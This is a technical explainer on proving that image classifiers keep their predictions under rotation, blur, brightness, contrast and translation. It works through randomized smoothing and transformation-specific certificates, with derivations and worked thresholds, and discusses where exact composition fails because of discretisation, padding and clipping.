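# Certifying image classifiers against rotation, blur and other semantic transformations

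## Transformations, certificates and randomized smoothing

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns one label from a fixed list. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, and good ones label ordinary photographs very accurately. However, the label can change when someone rotates the photograph by a few degrees, blurs it slightly or makes it brighter, even though a person would still see the same thing. Such changes are called semantic transformations. Each can be fully described by a few numbers, such as a rotation angle or a blur width, and normally leaves the meaning of the image intact.

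Certifying a classifier on a given image means proving that no transformation in a stated range changes its prediction. The best-developed methods were designed for a different threat, small amounts of noise added to the pixels. One of them, randomized smoothing, works with networks of any size, but in its original form it is almost useless against rotations and brightness changes because of how it measures the size of a change.

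### The attacker and the goal

The image φ(x, α) is the result of applying the transformation φ to the image x with parameter α. For rotation, α is an angle. For brightness, it is a constant added to every pixel, and for translation, it is the pair of horizontal and vertical shifts. The function φ is deterministic, so the same image and parameter always give the same result.

The threat model, meaning the statement of what an attacker may do, is short. Li, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *TSS* (the name abbreviates Transformation-Specific Smoothing), fix a set S of allowed parameters, for instance all angles between −30° and 30°, and let the attacker pick any α in S. It makes no difference whether the choice comes from a random guess or a long search. The attacker has no other freedom. If g is the classifier under attack, the defender wants to show that

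g(φ(x, α)) = g(x) for every α in S.

A proof of this statement is a certificate for x over the range S. With randomized smoothing, the proof relies on random samples, so it holds with a stated statistical confidence, commonly 99.9%. S must also include only transformations that preserve the correct label. For example, a 6 rotated by 180° looks like a 9, so a proof that the classifier labels both as 6 would be useless.

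Interest in such proofs followed a run of simple, successful attacks. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) attacked a ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories. They allowed rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to about 10% of the image size. For each image they tried a grid of combinations and counted the network as wrong if any one of them fooled it. Accuracy fell from 76% to 31%. Rotations alone reduced it to 45%, and shifts alone to 60%. Even a single random rotation and shift per image lowered accuracy by more than 12 points. Training on randomly rotated and shifted images raised worst-case accuracy on ImageNet by less than 3 points.

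Changes in colour and brightness can also fool classifiers. In *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) shifted the hue and saturation of all pixels by the same amount, without changing brightness. With up to 1,000 random tries per image, they cut a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, from 93.6% to 5.7%. A network hardened against small pixel noise reached only 8.4%. Li and colleagues tested brightness alone. When an attacker could shift it by up to 40% of the pixel range, the accuracy of an undefended ImageNet network fell from 74.4% to 18.4%. These networks are old, and the exact percentages matter less than the finding that hardening against pixel noise barely helped against colour shifts.

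### Three accuracies, and the trouble with grids

Robustness papers report three kinds of accuracy. *Clean accuracy*, which some papers call benign accuracy, is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. *Empirical robust accuracy* is the share that it still labels correctly under the attacks tried. *Certified accuracy* is the share that it labels correctly with a certificate that covers the whole stated range of transformations.

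Empirical robust accuracy depends on the strength of the attack. Engstrom and colleagues ran three attacks on the same ImageNet network over the same range of rotations and shifts. Following the gradient of the network's error, the standard method for pixel-noise attacks, left an accuracy of 63%. Trying ten random transformations per image left 48%, and a grid search over 31 angles and five shifts in each direction left 31%. The first two figures therefore overstated the network's robustness, and the third may too, since a better attack could lower it further. Certified accuracy is a lower bound. Apart from the small statistical risk in the certificates, no attack within the range, including one not yet invented, can bring the classifier's accuracy below it.

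The classifier's true robustness therefore lies between the two figures. A wide gap between them means that either the attacks were weak or the certificates were cautious. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes certificates as sound but not complete, meaning that a certified prediction is stable, but a prediction the method fails to certify may be stable too.

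A certificate also guarantees only that the prediction stays the same, not that it is correct. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that returns one class for every input with a fixed probability of 0.75. Every image receives a certificate even though the classifier is useless. Certified accuracy guards against this by counting only correct predictions, but measuring it requires a labelled test set.

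If the attacker can choose only the rotation angle, one can test the classifier on a grid of angles, such as 31 angles spaced two degrees apart over ±30°. A failure at any of them shows that the classifier is not robust on that image, but success at all 31 does not rule out a failure at 7.3°. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the angles that fooled the network for 50 ImageNet images and found them scattered among good angles, rather than grouped in one block at the large rotations. A bad angle can therefore easily lie between two good neighbours on the grid.

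A finer grid narrows the gaps without closing them. To turn a grid into a proof one needs two further facts: how much the image can change between one grid angle and the next, and how much change in the image the classifier can tolerate. For a large network trained in the ordinary way, nobody has a useful answer to the second question. Randomized smoothing supplies one. (Translation by whole pixels is an exception to all this. There are finitely many such shifts, so trying every one of them is a proof.)

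### How far away a brighter image is

Guarantees against added noise are stated in terms of the noise's ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. This is the ordinary straight-line distance between the original image and the noisy one. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a change with an ℓ2 norm of 1 could alter one pixel by the full range of 255 grey levels, a hundred pixels by 25 levels each, or a thousand pixels by 8 levels each (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*).

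A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input size for ImageNet, holds 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Adding 0.4 to each of them, and ignoring the clipping of values that rise above 1, gives a change of

0.4 × √150,528 ≈ 0.4 × 388 ≈ 155.

Current methods can certify radii on the order of 1 on ImageNet. The table below compares the certified accuracy that Cohen and colleagues reached in 2019 with the figures from *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024), which adapts pretrained networks for smoothing. The second column gives the largest uniform brightness change that fits within each radius.

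| ℓ2 radius | Largest uniform brightness shift inside it (grey levels out of 255) | Certified accuracy, 2019 | Certified accuracy, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 49% | 71.9% |
| 1.0 | 0.66 | 37% | 60.1% |
| 2.0 | 1.31 | 19% | 39.4% |

Five years of work greatly improved the accuracies, but a radius of 2 still covers a brightness shift of little more than one grey level, while the attack with 0.4 shifts brightness by 102 levels. Methods that avoid random sampling are no closer to covering that shift. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) presents a network of two billion parameters whose structure limits how fast its output can change, so its certificates have no statistical uncertainty. The network certifies 22.4% of ImageNet at radius 1.

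Rotation has the same problem. Turning a photograph by a few degrees moves its edges, which changes pixels along them from dark to bright or from bright to dark. The rotated image is therefore far from the original in ℓ2 distance, even though the two look alike to a person.

### Randomized smoothing for added noise

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier g, the smoothed classifier, from an ordinary network h, the base classifier. To classify an image x, g runs h on many copies of x, each with its own random noise added, and returns the most common class. Formally, g(x) is the class c with the largest probability P(h(x + ε) = c), where ε is the noise. The distribution of ε is called the smoothing distribution. In the standard version, the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, drawn independently for each pixel value.

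Suppose that h assigns noisy copies of x to the top class with probability at least pA, and to any other class with probability at most pB. Cohen and colleagues proved that g then returns the same class for every image within ℓ2 distance

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

of x. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution: Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33, because a standard normal variable falls below 2.33 in 99% of cases. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16.

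The argument is easiest to follow with two classes, A and B. An attacker adds some change δ to x, and the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, so that it now centres on x + δ. The two clouds overlap heavily when δ is small compared with σ, and for that reason the share of copies that h calls A cannot collapse at once. How low can it go? All we know about h is that it says A on at least a share pA of the original cloud. Among all base classifiers with that property, the worst is the one that gives up the most A-labelled probability when the cloud moves. By an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on the best way to tell two distributions apart, this worst case has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with A on the near side and B on the far side. The boundary lies at distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x. Once the attacker has moved the centre a distance ‖δ‖ towards it, the share of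 A is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA). With the numbers above, a change of norm 1 could reduce the share of A from 99% to about 63% but no further, and the majority vote would survive. At 1.16 the worst case reaches a tie.

The proof makes no assumptions about the architecture or training of h, so the method scales to networks that other techniques cannot handle. Cohen and colleagues also showed that the bound is tight. For any change with a norm larger than R, some base classifier has the same probabilities pA and pB but leads g to a different answer. Getting a larger radius from Gaussian noise requires a higher pA, a larger σ or additional knowledge about h.

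### Estimating the probability by sampling

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so it is estimated by sampling noise. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues first runs the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the top class. It then runs the classifier on 100,000 fresh copies and counts the number k that land in that class. It uses fresh copies because a class picked for doing well in one sample will tend to look better in that sample than it really is.

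The raw share k/n would overstate pA about half the time, and an overstated pA gives a radius that may be too large. The procedure therefore uses Clopper and Pearson's lower confidence bound, the value of p at which a count of k or more out of n would have a probability of 0.1%. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, write it as a quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, which any statistics package can compute. The procedure sets pB to 1 − pA, the highest probability any other class could have, so the radius simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(pA). It abstains if the lower bound on pA is not above one half. For each image, the chance that it returns a radius within which g is not constant is at most 0.1%, whatever the attacker does.

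The certified radius depends on the number of noisy copies sampled. Take σ = 0.5 again and suppose that 99% of the copies land in the top class. With 100,000 copies, the lower bound on pA is about 0.989 and the radius is about 1.15, close to the 1.16 that pA = 0.99 would give. With 1,000 copies, the bound drops to about 0.976 and the radius to 0.99. Even when all the copies agree, the radius is limited because a finite sample can never show that pA equals 1. The maximum is about 1.2 for 1,000 copies and 1.9 for 100,000, so using a hundred times as many copies increases it by little more than half.

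This makes certification slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds for each ImageNet image, so they certified a subset of 500. Certifying all 50,000 test images would take more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, according to *RRISE* (2026). Fewer copies are enough for small radii. Zargarbashi and colleagues used 2,000 copies per image and certified 56% of ImageNet at a radius of 0.14. Prediction without a certificate is much faster, taking about 0.15 seconds with 100 copies.

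The theorem holds for any base classifier, but a network not trained on noisy images will predict many different classes when noise is added, so pA is too low to be useful. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained theirs on noisy images. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) avoided retraining by putting a pretrained diffusion model, which removes noise from images, in front of an ordinary classifier and treating the pair as the base classifier. This raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 to 71%.

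Even with better denoising, the method cannot certify against the brightness attack, which would require a radius of 155. When all 100,000 noisy copies agree, the certified radius is about 3.8σ, so a radius of 155 would need a σ of about 41. Pixel values run only from 0 to 1, so that much noise would leave no trace of the photograph. Accuracy suffers at far lower noise levels. In the 2019 experiments, clean accuracy fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1.

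Gaussian pixel noise is wasteful against a brightness change because it protects against every change of a given length in a space of 150,528 dimensions, and nearly all of those changes look like static. Changing the brightness moves an image along a single line in that space, so it makes more sense to randomize the brightness itself. This means drawing many random values of α, running the base classifier on each φ(x, α), and taking the majority vote. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the formula for R still holds, with the radius now in units of the parameter (degrees of rotation, for example) instead of ℓ2 distance. The proof requires that applying the transformation twice give exactly the same image as applying it once with the two parameters added together. Brightness changes meet this condition as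 long as no values are clipped, but rotations of a pixel image don't, because each rotation interpolates new pixel values from the old ones.

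## Blur, brightness and translation: transformations that compose exactly

Smoothing over a transformation's parameter requires exact composition because the attacker changes the image before the defender receives it. If the attacker uses parameter α and the defender draws β, the base classifier receives φ(φ(x, α), β), which has been transformed twice. But the probabilities used in a certificate come from copies of the original image, φ(x, β), which have been transformed once. A proof has to connect the two cases, which is possible whenever two successive transformations are equivalent to a single one.

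### Resolvable and additive transformations

Li and colleagues call a transformation φ resolvable if for every α there is a function γ_α, the resolving function, such that

φ(φ(x, α), β) = φ(x, γ_α(β)) for every image x and every β.

The function γ_α maps the defender's parameter β to the parameter of a single transformation that has the same effect as applying the transformations with parameters α and β. It may depend on α but not on the image. If γ_α(β) = α + β, the transformation is additive. Brightness is the simplest example, because adding 0.1 to every pixel and then 0.2 is the same as adding 0.3.

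The definition also puts three regularity conditions on γ_α. It must be injective, so that two different values of β never give the same combined parameter. It must be continuously differentiable. And its Jacobian must never vanish, which for a single parameter means that the derivative is never zero. Together the conditions ensure that a random parameter still has an ordinary probability density after γ_α has acted on it. If β has density f₀, then γ_α(β) has density

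f₁(z) = f₀(γ_α⁻¹(z)) · |det J(z)|

at every z that γ_α can reach, where J is the Jacobian of the inverse function γ_α⁻¹, and density zero everywhere else.

Gaussian blur shows why the choice of parameter matters. Blurring with a kernel of radius 3 pixels (its standard deviation) and then with one of radius 4 gives the same result as a single blur of radius 5, because the squares add (9 + 16 = 25). With the radius as the parameter, the resolving function would be γ_a(b) = √(a² + b²). Its derivative is zero at b = 0, which violates the third condition, and the density of the combined radius can become infinite at a. With the squared radius as the parameter, the resolving function is γ_α(β) = α + β, whose derivative is always 1, so neither problem occurs.

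### From an attacked image to a shifted distribution

Let ε₀ be a random parameter drawn from the smoothing distribution, and write q(y | x; ε₀) for the probability that the base classifier returns class y on φ(x, ε₀). If φ is resolvable, then

q(y | φ(x, α); ε₀) = q(y | x; γ_α(ε₀)).

The left side of the equation uses the attacked image and the usual smoothing distribution. The right side uses the original image and a different distribution, that of ε₁ = γ_α(ε₀). The equation follows from the definition because the base classifier receives exactly the same random images on both sides.

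The attack on the image can therefore be treated as a change in the noise distribution. For an additive transformation, it shifts the whole distribution by α. If the base classifier returns class A with probability at least pA when the parameter follows ε₀, the remaining problem is to find how low that probability can fall when the parameter follows ε₁. Both distributions are on a line or in a space of a few dimensions.

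### The worst possible base classifier

Li and colleagues answer this with a general theorem that holds for any two distributions with densities f₀ and f₁, even if they are not Gaussian and neither is a shifted copy of the other.

Fix the image x. Any base classifier then divides the parameter values into those for which it returns A and those for which it returns something else. Imagine designing this division to do as much damage as possible. The values with label A must have a total probability of at least pA under f₀, because the samples have established that much. Under f₁ they should have as little probability as possible. A parameter value z is a good choice if it counts for a lot under f₀ and for little under f₁, so the worst design sorts the values by the likelihood ratio

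Λ(z) = f₁(z) / f₀(z)

and gives label A to those with the lowest ratios until their probability under f₀ reaches pA. All other values get a different label. This is the Neyman–Pearson argument that Cohen and colleagues used for pixel noise, now applied to transformation parameters.

To see that no design does worse, let S be the set of low-ratio values and t the ratio at its edge, so that f₁ ≤ t·f₀ inside S and f₁ ≥ t·f₀ outside it. Start with the classifier that returns A exactly on S. Any other classifier that returns A with the same probability pA under f₀ removes the label A from some values inside S and gives it to some values outside, and these two groups have equal probability under f₀. Under f₁, the removed values have at most t times that probability and the added values have at least t times it, so the exchange cannot reduce the probability of A.

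The probability that remains is ξ(pA). More generally, ξ(p) is the lowest probability that a label can have under f₁ if it has probability p under f₀. When many parameter values share the ratio at the edge of S, S includes only as many of them as keep its probability under f₀ at or below p. The theorem as printed omits this restriction, but the proof uses it. The restriction matters for some distributions, including the exponential noise used for blur below.

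Class A therefore keeps a probability of at least ξ(pA). For any rival class B, the samples show that "not B" has probability at least 1 − pB, so after the attack "not B" still has at least ξ(1 − pB), and B has at most 1 − ξ(1 − pB). Class A is sure to win if ξ(pA) exceeds that figure, which gives the condition

ξ(pA) + ξ(1 − pB) > 1.

To certify an image, the defender first estimates pA and pB by sampling, with the same confidence bounds as for pixel noise. The defender then checks whether the condition holds for every α in the range S, without running the network again.

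With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ and an additive transformation, Λ rises or falls steadily along the line, so the worst classifier says A on one side of a threshold and something else on the other. That gives ξ(p) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |α|/σ), and the condition reduces to |α| < R, with the same formula for R as for pixel noise. For several additive parameters, each with its own standard deviation σᵢ, it becomes

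The certificate holds when √(Σ(αᵢ/σᵢ)²) < ½ · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)). *GSmooth* (2022) derives its certificate from the gradient of the smoothed class probability with respect to the parameter, and its results for translation and blur agree with this condition. *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) also certifies resolvable transformations, by bounding how fast the smoothed classifier's output can change with the parameters.

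### A certificate for brightness

Suppose the attacker may add any constant between −0.4 and 0.4 to every pixel, which is up to 102 grey levels in either direction. Li and colleagues smooth with Gaussian brightness shifts of standard deviation 0.4. Setting pB = 1 − pA, as is usual, the condition becomes

0.4 < 0.4 · Φ⁻¹(pA), or pA > Φ(1) ≈ 0.841.

So the base classifier has to return the right class on about 84% of randomly brightened and darkened copies. This threshold applies to the lower confidence bound, so the observed share must be slightly higher. With 100,000 samples and 99.9% confidence, 84.5% is enough.

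Pixel noise would need a standard deviation of about 41 to cover the same attack. Smoothing over brightness needs only 0.4 because it does not protect against perturbations in other directions in pixel space.

### A certificate for Gaussian blur

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel by a weighted average of its neighbours. In one dimension, the weights for squared radius α are

G_α(k) = exp(−k²/(2α)) / √(2πα),

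where k is the distance from the pixel. Blurring twice means convolving with G_α and then with G_β. Convolution is associative, so this equals one convolution with the combined kernel G_α * G_β. The Fourier transform of G_α at frequency ω is exp(−2π²αω²), and the transform of a convolution is the product of the transforms. Multiplying the two exponentials adds their exponents, so G_α * G_β = G_{α+β} and blur is additive. The same proof works in two dimensions.

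Unlike a brightness shift, blur goes in only one direction, since no negative blur can undo it. Gaussian noise, which would produce negative parameters half the time, is therefore out. Li and colleagues use an exponential distribution instead, for which small blurs are the most likely and large ones become steadily rarer. If its mean is m, the theorem certifies every squared radius

α < −m · ln(1 − pA + pB).

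For a range up to α = 36, a kernel radius of 6 pixels, and m = 10, setting pB = 1 − pA gives

2(1 − pA) < e^(−3.6) ≈ 0.0273, or pA > 0.986.

After an attack with α = 36, every copy that the base classifier receives has a total squared radius above 36. Samples from the original image reach that region only 2.73% of the time, but because the noise is exponential, those that do follow exactly the same distribution as the copies of the attacked image. The vote on the attacked image therefore depends only on how the classifier labels that 2.73%. In the worst case, every disagreement observed on the original image falls there. Class A still keeps its majority as long as disagreements make up less than half of 2.73% of all samples, or about 1.37%. With a smaller blur, more of the original samples fall in the corresponding region, so class A keeps its majority there too.

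The restriction missing from the printed theorem matters here because Λ takes only two values, zero below α and a constant above it, so all parameter values above 36 are tied. Without the restriction, the requirement would be 0.973 instead of 0.986, and the certificate would be wrong.

A network trained without blurred images is unlikely to give the same answer on 98.6% of the blurred copies of an image. Li and colleagues therefore train their base classifiers on randomly transformed images, usually drawing the transformations from the smoothing distribution, and add a penalty for giving different answers on different copies of an image. The next section compares the exponential with other distributions.

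### Translation and the edge of the image

Translation moves the image by k₁ pixels horizontally and k₂ vertically. Gaussian noise produces fractions of a pixel, so Li and colleagues round each random shift to the nearest whole number before applying it. They describe the result as additive, which is not quite true for arbitrary real numbers. Two shifts of 0.4 each round to zero, while a single shift of 0.8 rounds to one pixel. But an attacker who moves an image on a pixel grid can only use whole numbers, and if the attacker's shift α is whole, rounding α + β gives α plus the rounded random shift β, which is enough for the proof. The certificate then covers every whole-pixel shift with √(k₁² + k₂²) < σΦ⁻¹(pA).

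The edge of the image is harder to handle. Shifting an image to the right leaves an empty strip on the left and pushes content out on the right. Li and colleagues fill the empty strip by reflecting the image at its edge, and note that filling it with black would break additivity. For example, shifting the row of pixels (1, 2, 3, 4) right by one pixel and then left by one adds up to no shift, so an additive transformation would return the original row. With black padding, the first shift gives (0, 1, 2, 3) and the second gives (1, 2, 3, 0), which has lost the 4.

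Reflection padding also fails to compose exactly if the attacker hands over a cropped image. Shifting the row (1, 2, 3, 4) one pixel to the right gives (2, 1, 2, 3), and shifting it back gives (1, 2, 3, 2), so the 4 is lost. Reflected shifts are additive only if each one acts on an endless plane tiled with mirror images of the original and cropping happens last. A defender who receives an ordinary image file has no access to that plane. Wrap-around padding, in which content leaving on the right returns on the left, does compose exactly. The same two shifts give (4, 1, 2, 3) and then (1, 2, 3, 4) again. The strip affected by padding can be wide, since the ImageNet experiments use shifts of up to 100 pixels on images 224 pixels across.

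For translation alone, the defender can try every whole-pixel shift instead of smoothing, which Li and colleagues note also works with black padding. There are about 31,400 such shifts within a radius of 100 pixels, fewer than the 100,000 samples the smoothing certificate uses. Smoothing over translation is more useful when translation is combined with continuous changes, because the defender can't try every combination.

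### Brightness with contrast

A change of contrast multiplies every pixel by a positive factor. Li and colleagues write the combined transformation as

φ(x, (k, b)) = e^k · (x + b),

where b is the brightness shift and e^k the contrast factor. Applying (k, b) and then (k′, b′) gives

e^(k′) · (e^k · (x + b) + b′) = e^(k+k′) · (x + b + e^(−k)·b′).

This is again a change of brightness and contrast, with parameters k + k′ and b + e^(−k)·b′. The transformation is therefore resolvable, and the Jacobian determinant of its resolving function is e^(−k), which is never zero. It isn't additive, because the attacker's contrast change rescales the defender's brightness noise. If the attacker halves the contrast, a random brightness shift the defender adds afterwards is twice as large relative to the picture.

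Suppose the smoothing distribution is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ for k and τ for b. An attack with (k, b) shifts the distribution's centre by (k, b) and changes its spread in brightness from τ to e^(−k)·τ. When both change, the likelihood ratio leads to expressions with no convenient closed form. Li and colleagues avoid these expressions by inserting an intermediate distribution with the new spread but the old centre. The proof first goes from the original distribution to the intermediate one, where only the spread changes, and then to the attacked distribution, where only the centre changes.

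Lower contrast widens the brightness noise. The worst classifier for the step to the bridge then says A for small brightness shifts and something else for large ones in either direction, because widening moves probability outwards. If A had probability p before, it now has at least

2Φ(e^k · Φ⁻¹((1 + p)/2)) − 1 for k ≤ 0.

Higher contrast narrows the noise, so the worst classifier says A only for large shifts, and the bound is

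2(1 − Φ(e^k · Φ⁻¹(1 − p/2))) for k > 0.

Call the result p̃A. The remaining step is an ordinary Gaussian shift, and with p̃B = 1 − p̃A the certificate holds if

√((k/σ)² + (b/(e^(−k)·τ))²) < Φ⁻¹(p̃A).

To cover a whole rectangle of contrasts and brightnesses, it is enough to check the two corners that pair the highest and lowest contrast with the largest brightness shift, after replacing e^(−k) with 1 wherever it exceeds 1. The left side then grows with |k| and |b|, and p̃A shrinks as k moves away from zero, so no point inside the rectangle can be harder to certify than these corners.

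In their experiments, Li and colleagues describe attacks as (1 + c)x + b, with the brightness shift added after the contrast change. A contrast range of ±40% therefore means that k runs from ln 0.6 ≈ −0.51 to ln 1.4 ≈ 0.34, which is not symmetric, and the brightness term in the square root becomes b/τ. For changes of up to 40% in both, with σ = τ = 0.4, the low-contrast corner gives √(1.28² + 1²) ≈ 1.62, so p̃A must exceed 0.948. Converting back, pA must exceed about 0.9988. At the high-contrast corner, pA needs to exceed only about 0.93.

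That is a steep rise from the 0.841 needed for brightness alone. The bridge accounts for part of the increase. The worst-case classifier for a change in spread predicts A in a central band, while the worst-case classifier for a shift in the centre predicts A on one side of a straight line. No classifier can be both, so the combined bound is valid but looser than necessary.

### All four together

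Blur, translation, brightness and contrast can be combined into one transformation with five parameters. On an idealised image without borders, their order does not matter, except for that of brightness and contrast, which the formula above fixes. Brightness and contrast changes treat every pixel alike, and blur takes averages with weights that sum to one, so it leaves an added constant unchanged. When two combined transformations are applied in turn, their parameters add, except for brightness, which the first contrast change rescales as before.

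The proof of Li and colleagues therefore needs only the same bridge. With exponential noise of mean m for the squared blur radius α_B and Gaussian noise for everything else, the certificate holds if

p̃A > 1 − e^(−α_B/m) · (1 − Φ(d)),

where d is the length of the attack in the other four parameters, each divided by its own standard deviation. (One of the two places where the formula appears in the paper omits Φ.) The factor e^(−α_B/m) is the share of samples with more blur than the attacker can apply, as in the blur certificate. Within that share, the other changes amount to a Gaussian shift of length d. With no shift, d = 0 and the condition is the one for blur alone.

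The table applies these formulas to the ranges and noise levels that Li and colleagues used on ImageNet. Contrast and brightness follow the (1 + c)x + b convention.

| Transformation | Range to certify | Smoothing noise | pA must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±0.4 | Gaussian, 0.4 | 0.841 |
| Blur | squared radius up to 36 | exponential, mean 10 | 0.986 |
| Translation | up to 100 pixels | Gaussian, 30 pixels per axis | 0.9996 |
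| Brightness and contrast | ±40% each | Gaussian, 0.4 each | 0.9988 |
| All four | squared blur radius up to 10, translation up to 10 pixels, brightness and contrast ±20% each | exponential, mean 5; Gaussian, 20 pixels per axis and 0.4 each | 0.995 |

The last row requires nearly unanimous votes even though it covers much smaller changes than the rows above it. Still, 100,000 samples are enough to meet all these thresholds, because they can establish a pA of up to about 0.9999.

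### Where exact composition fails

Every certificate in the table requires the equation φ(φ(x, α), β) = φ(x, γ_α(β)) to hold exactly at every pixel. A neural network may respond to tiny differences, so an approximate equality does not establish the certificate without a further argument. On a computer, the equation holds only approximately for most of these transformations, and the size of the error varies widely.

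For blur, the gap between the proof and the software is small. The proof of additivity uses a continuous Gaussian, whereas software uses a finite list of weights, usually obtained by sampling the Gaussian at whole-pixel distances and rescaling the weights to sum to one. This is very accurate for broad kernels but poor for narrow ones. With a squared radius of 0.1, nearly all the weight falls on the central pixel, and the actual squared radius of the sampled kernel is about 0.013. At 0.5, the error is below 1%. If the squared radius is drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 10, about 5% of the draws fall below 0.5. These draws matter even less if the attacker has already blurred the image strongly, since a little extra blur hardly changes a smooth picture.

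Lindeberg's 1990 theory provides an exact alternative by starting from a discrete grid instead of a continuous line. Its kernel has weights e^(−s)·Iₙ(s), where s is the squared radius, n the distance in pixels and Iₙ a modified Bessel function. According to *Discrete approximations of Gaussian smoothing and Gaussian derivatives* (2023), the weights sum to one, the variance equals s exactly, and blurring with s₁ and then s₂ exactly equals blurring once with s₁ + s₂. *Approximation properties relative to continuous scale space for hybrid discretizations* (2024) reports that this kernel also avoids both the problems of sampled Gaussians at very fine scales and the scale offset caused by averaging the Gaussian over each pixel.

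Lindeberg's kernel still has infinitely many weights, so in practice one has to cut off its tails, as *Idealized computational models for auditory receptive fields* (2014) does. The blurs then no longer compose exactly. If every kernel stops at three times its radius, a blur of radius 3 followed by one of radius 4 reaches 21 pixels, while the single blur of radius 5 reaches only 15. The weights at such distances are tiny, and cutting farther out makes them as small as one likes. However, a certificate for Lindeberg's kernel covers only images blurred with that kernel, and an attacker with ordinary editing software will probably use a sampled Gaussian.

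Image borders cause fewer problems for blur than for translation. If an image is extended by reflection at its borders and then blurred with a symmetric kernel, the result is still symmetric about those borders. A defender who crops the result and reflects it again recovers the same extended image, so two blurs compose exactly. Combining blur with translation brings the border problem back, because a shifted image is no longer symmetric about its borders.

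Rounding an attacked image to 8 bits can introduce an error comparable to the radii that pixel-noise certificates achieve on ImageNet. An image file stores each value as one of 256 levels, so saving the image moves each value by up to half a level, or 1/510. Over 150,528 values, this adds up to an ℓ2 distance of at most 0.76, and typically about 0.44 if the rounding errors are spread evenly. In principle, the defender can cover this error by adding pixel noise to the smoothing distribution. With brightness noise of 0.4 and pixel noise of 0.5, covering a brightness shift of 0.4 together with any rounding error up to 0.76 raises the required pA from 0.841 to about 0.966. The base classifier must also classify very noisy images, which lowers its accuracy.

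Clipping is the most serious gap. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so a pixel of 0.8 that an attacker brightens by 0.4 ends up at 1. If the defender's random shift is then −0.4, the pixel becomes 0.6 instead of returning to 0.8. The attacker's shift sets every pixel between 0.6 and 1 to the same value, which erases detail in the bright parts of the picture. Li and colleagues state that they certify brightness and contrast changes without clipping, to match most of the methods they compare against. Their guarantee is exact for an attacked image whose values all stay between 0 and 1, provided that the defender does not clip the random copies either. But an image that stays in range for every shift from −0.4 to 0.4 can only have values between 0.4 and 0.6, so it must be a low-contrast grey picture.

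Pixel noise can cover rounding error, but clipping error is too large. If clipping cuts only a tenth of the values, by 0.2 each, the ℓ2 distance is already about 24.5. Li and colleagues suggest treating the clipping limits as additional transformation parameters, but this doesn't directly fit their definition, which requires an injective resolving function. When one clip follows another, the tighter limit applies, so many different second limits produce the same image.

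For brightness changes alone, the 8-bit format that causes the rounding error also makes it possible to check every attacked image. If the original image is stored in 8 bits, adding a constant and rounding shifts every value by the same whole number of levels, so a range of ±0.4 contains only 205 different attacked images. Running the classifier on each of them, with clipping included, gives a complete proof without smoothing. With contrast, blur and translation as well, there are far too many possible images to check.

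## How the choice of noise sets the certified range

The general theorem works for any smoothing distribution with a density, so the defender can choose the noise. This choice determines the size of the range certified at a given vote share pA. It also affects pA itself, since wide noise can lower it by making images harder for the base classifier to recognise. Good noise therefore has to certify a large range at a given pA while keeping that pA attainable.

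### Deriving the radius for Gaussian and exponential noise

Take an additive transformation with one parameter and an attack of size α > 0. For Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the likelihood ratio is

Λ(z) = exp((αz − α²/2)/σ²),

which rises with z. The worst base classifier therefore has a single threshold, and the condition ξ(pA) + ξ(1 − pB) > 1 becomes

Φ⁻¹(pA) − α/σ > Φ⁻¹(pB) + α/σ,

and solving for α gives the familiar radius (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

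Exponential noise has density λe^(−λz) for z ≥ 0 and mean 1/λ. After the shift, no parameter value lies below α, and above α the density is e^(λα) times what it was. The worst classifier first gives label A to the whole interval below α, since those values have probability 1 − e^(−λα) before the attack and none after it. Only the rest of pA survives, multiplied by e^(λα):

ξ(pA) = e^(λα) · (pA − 1 + e^(−λα)) = 1 − e^(λα) · (1 − pA).

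In the same way, ξ(1 − pB) = 1 − e^(λα) · pB. Adding the two gives the condition already used for blur, with 1/λ in place of m:

α < −ln(1 − pA + pB) / λ.

Li and colleagues use inconsistent notation for this distribution in their paper. In the general formula, they write Exp(1/λ) for the density above, so the number in brackets is the mean. But in their experiment tables, Exp(1/10) stands for noise with a mean of 10, so the number is the rate.

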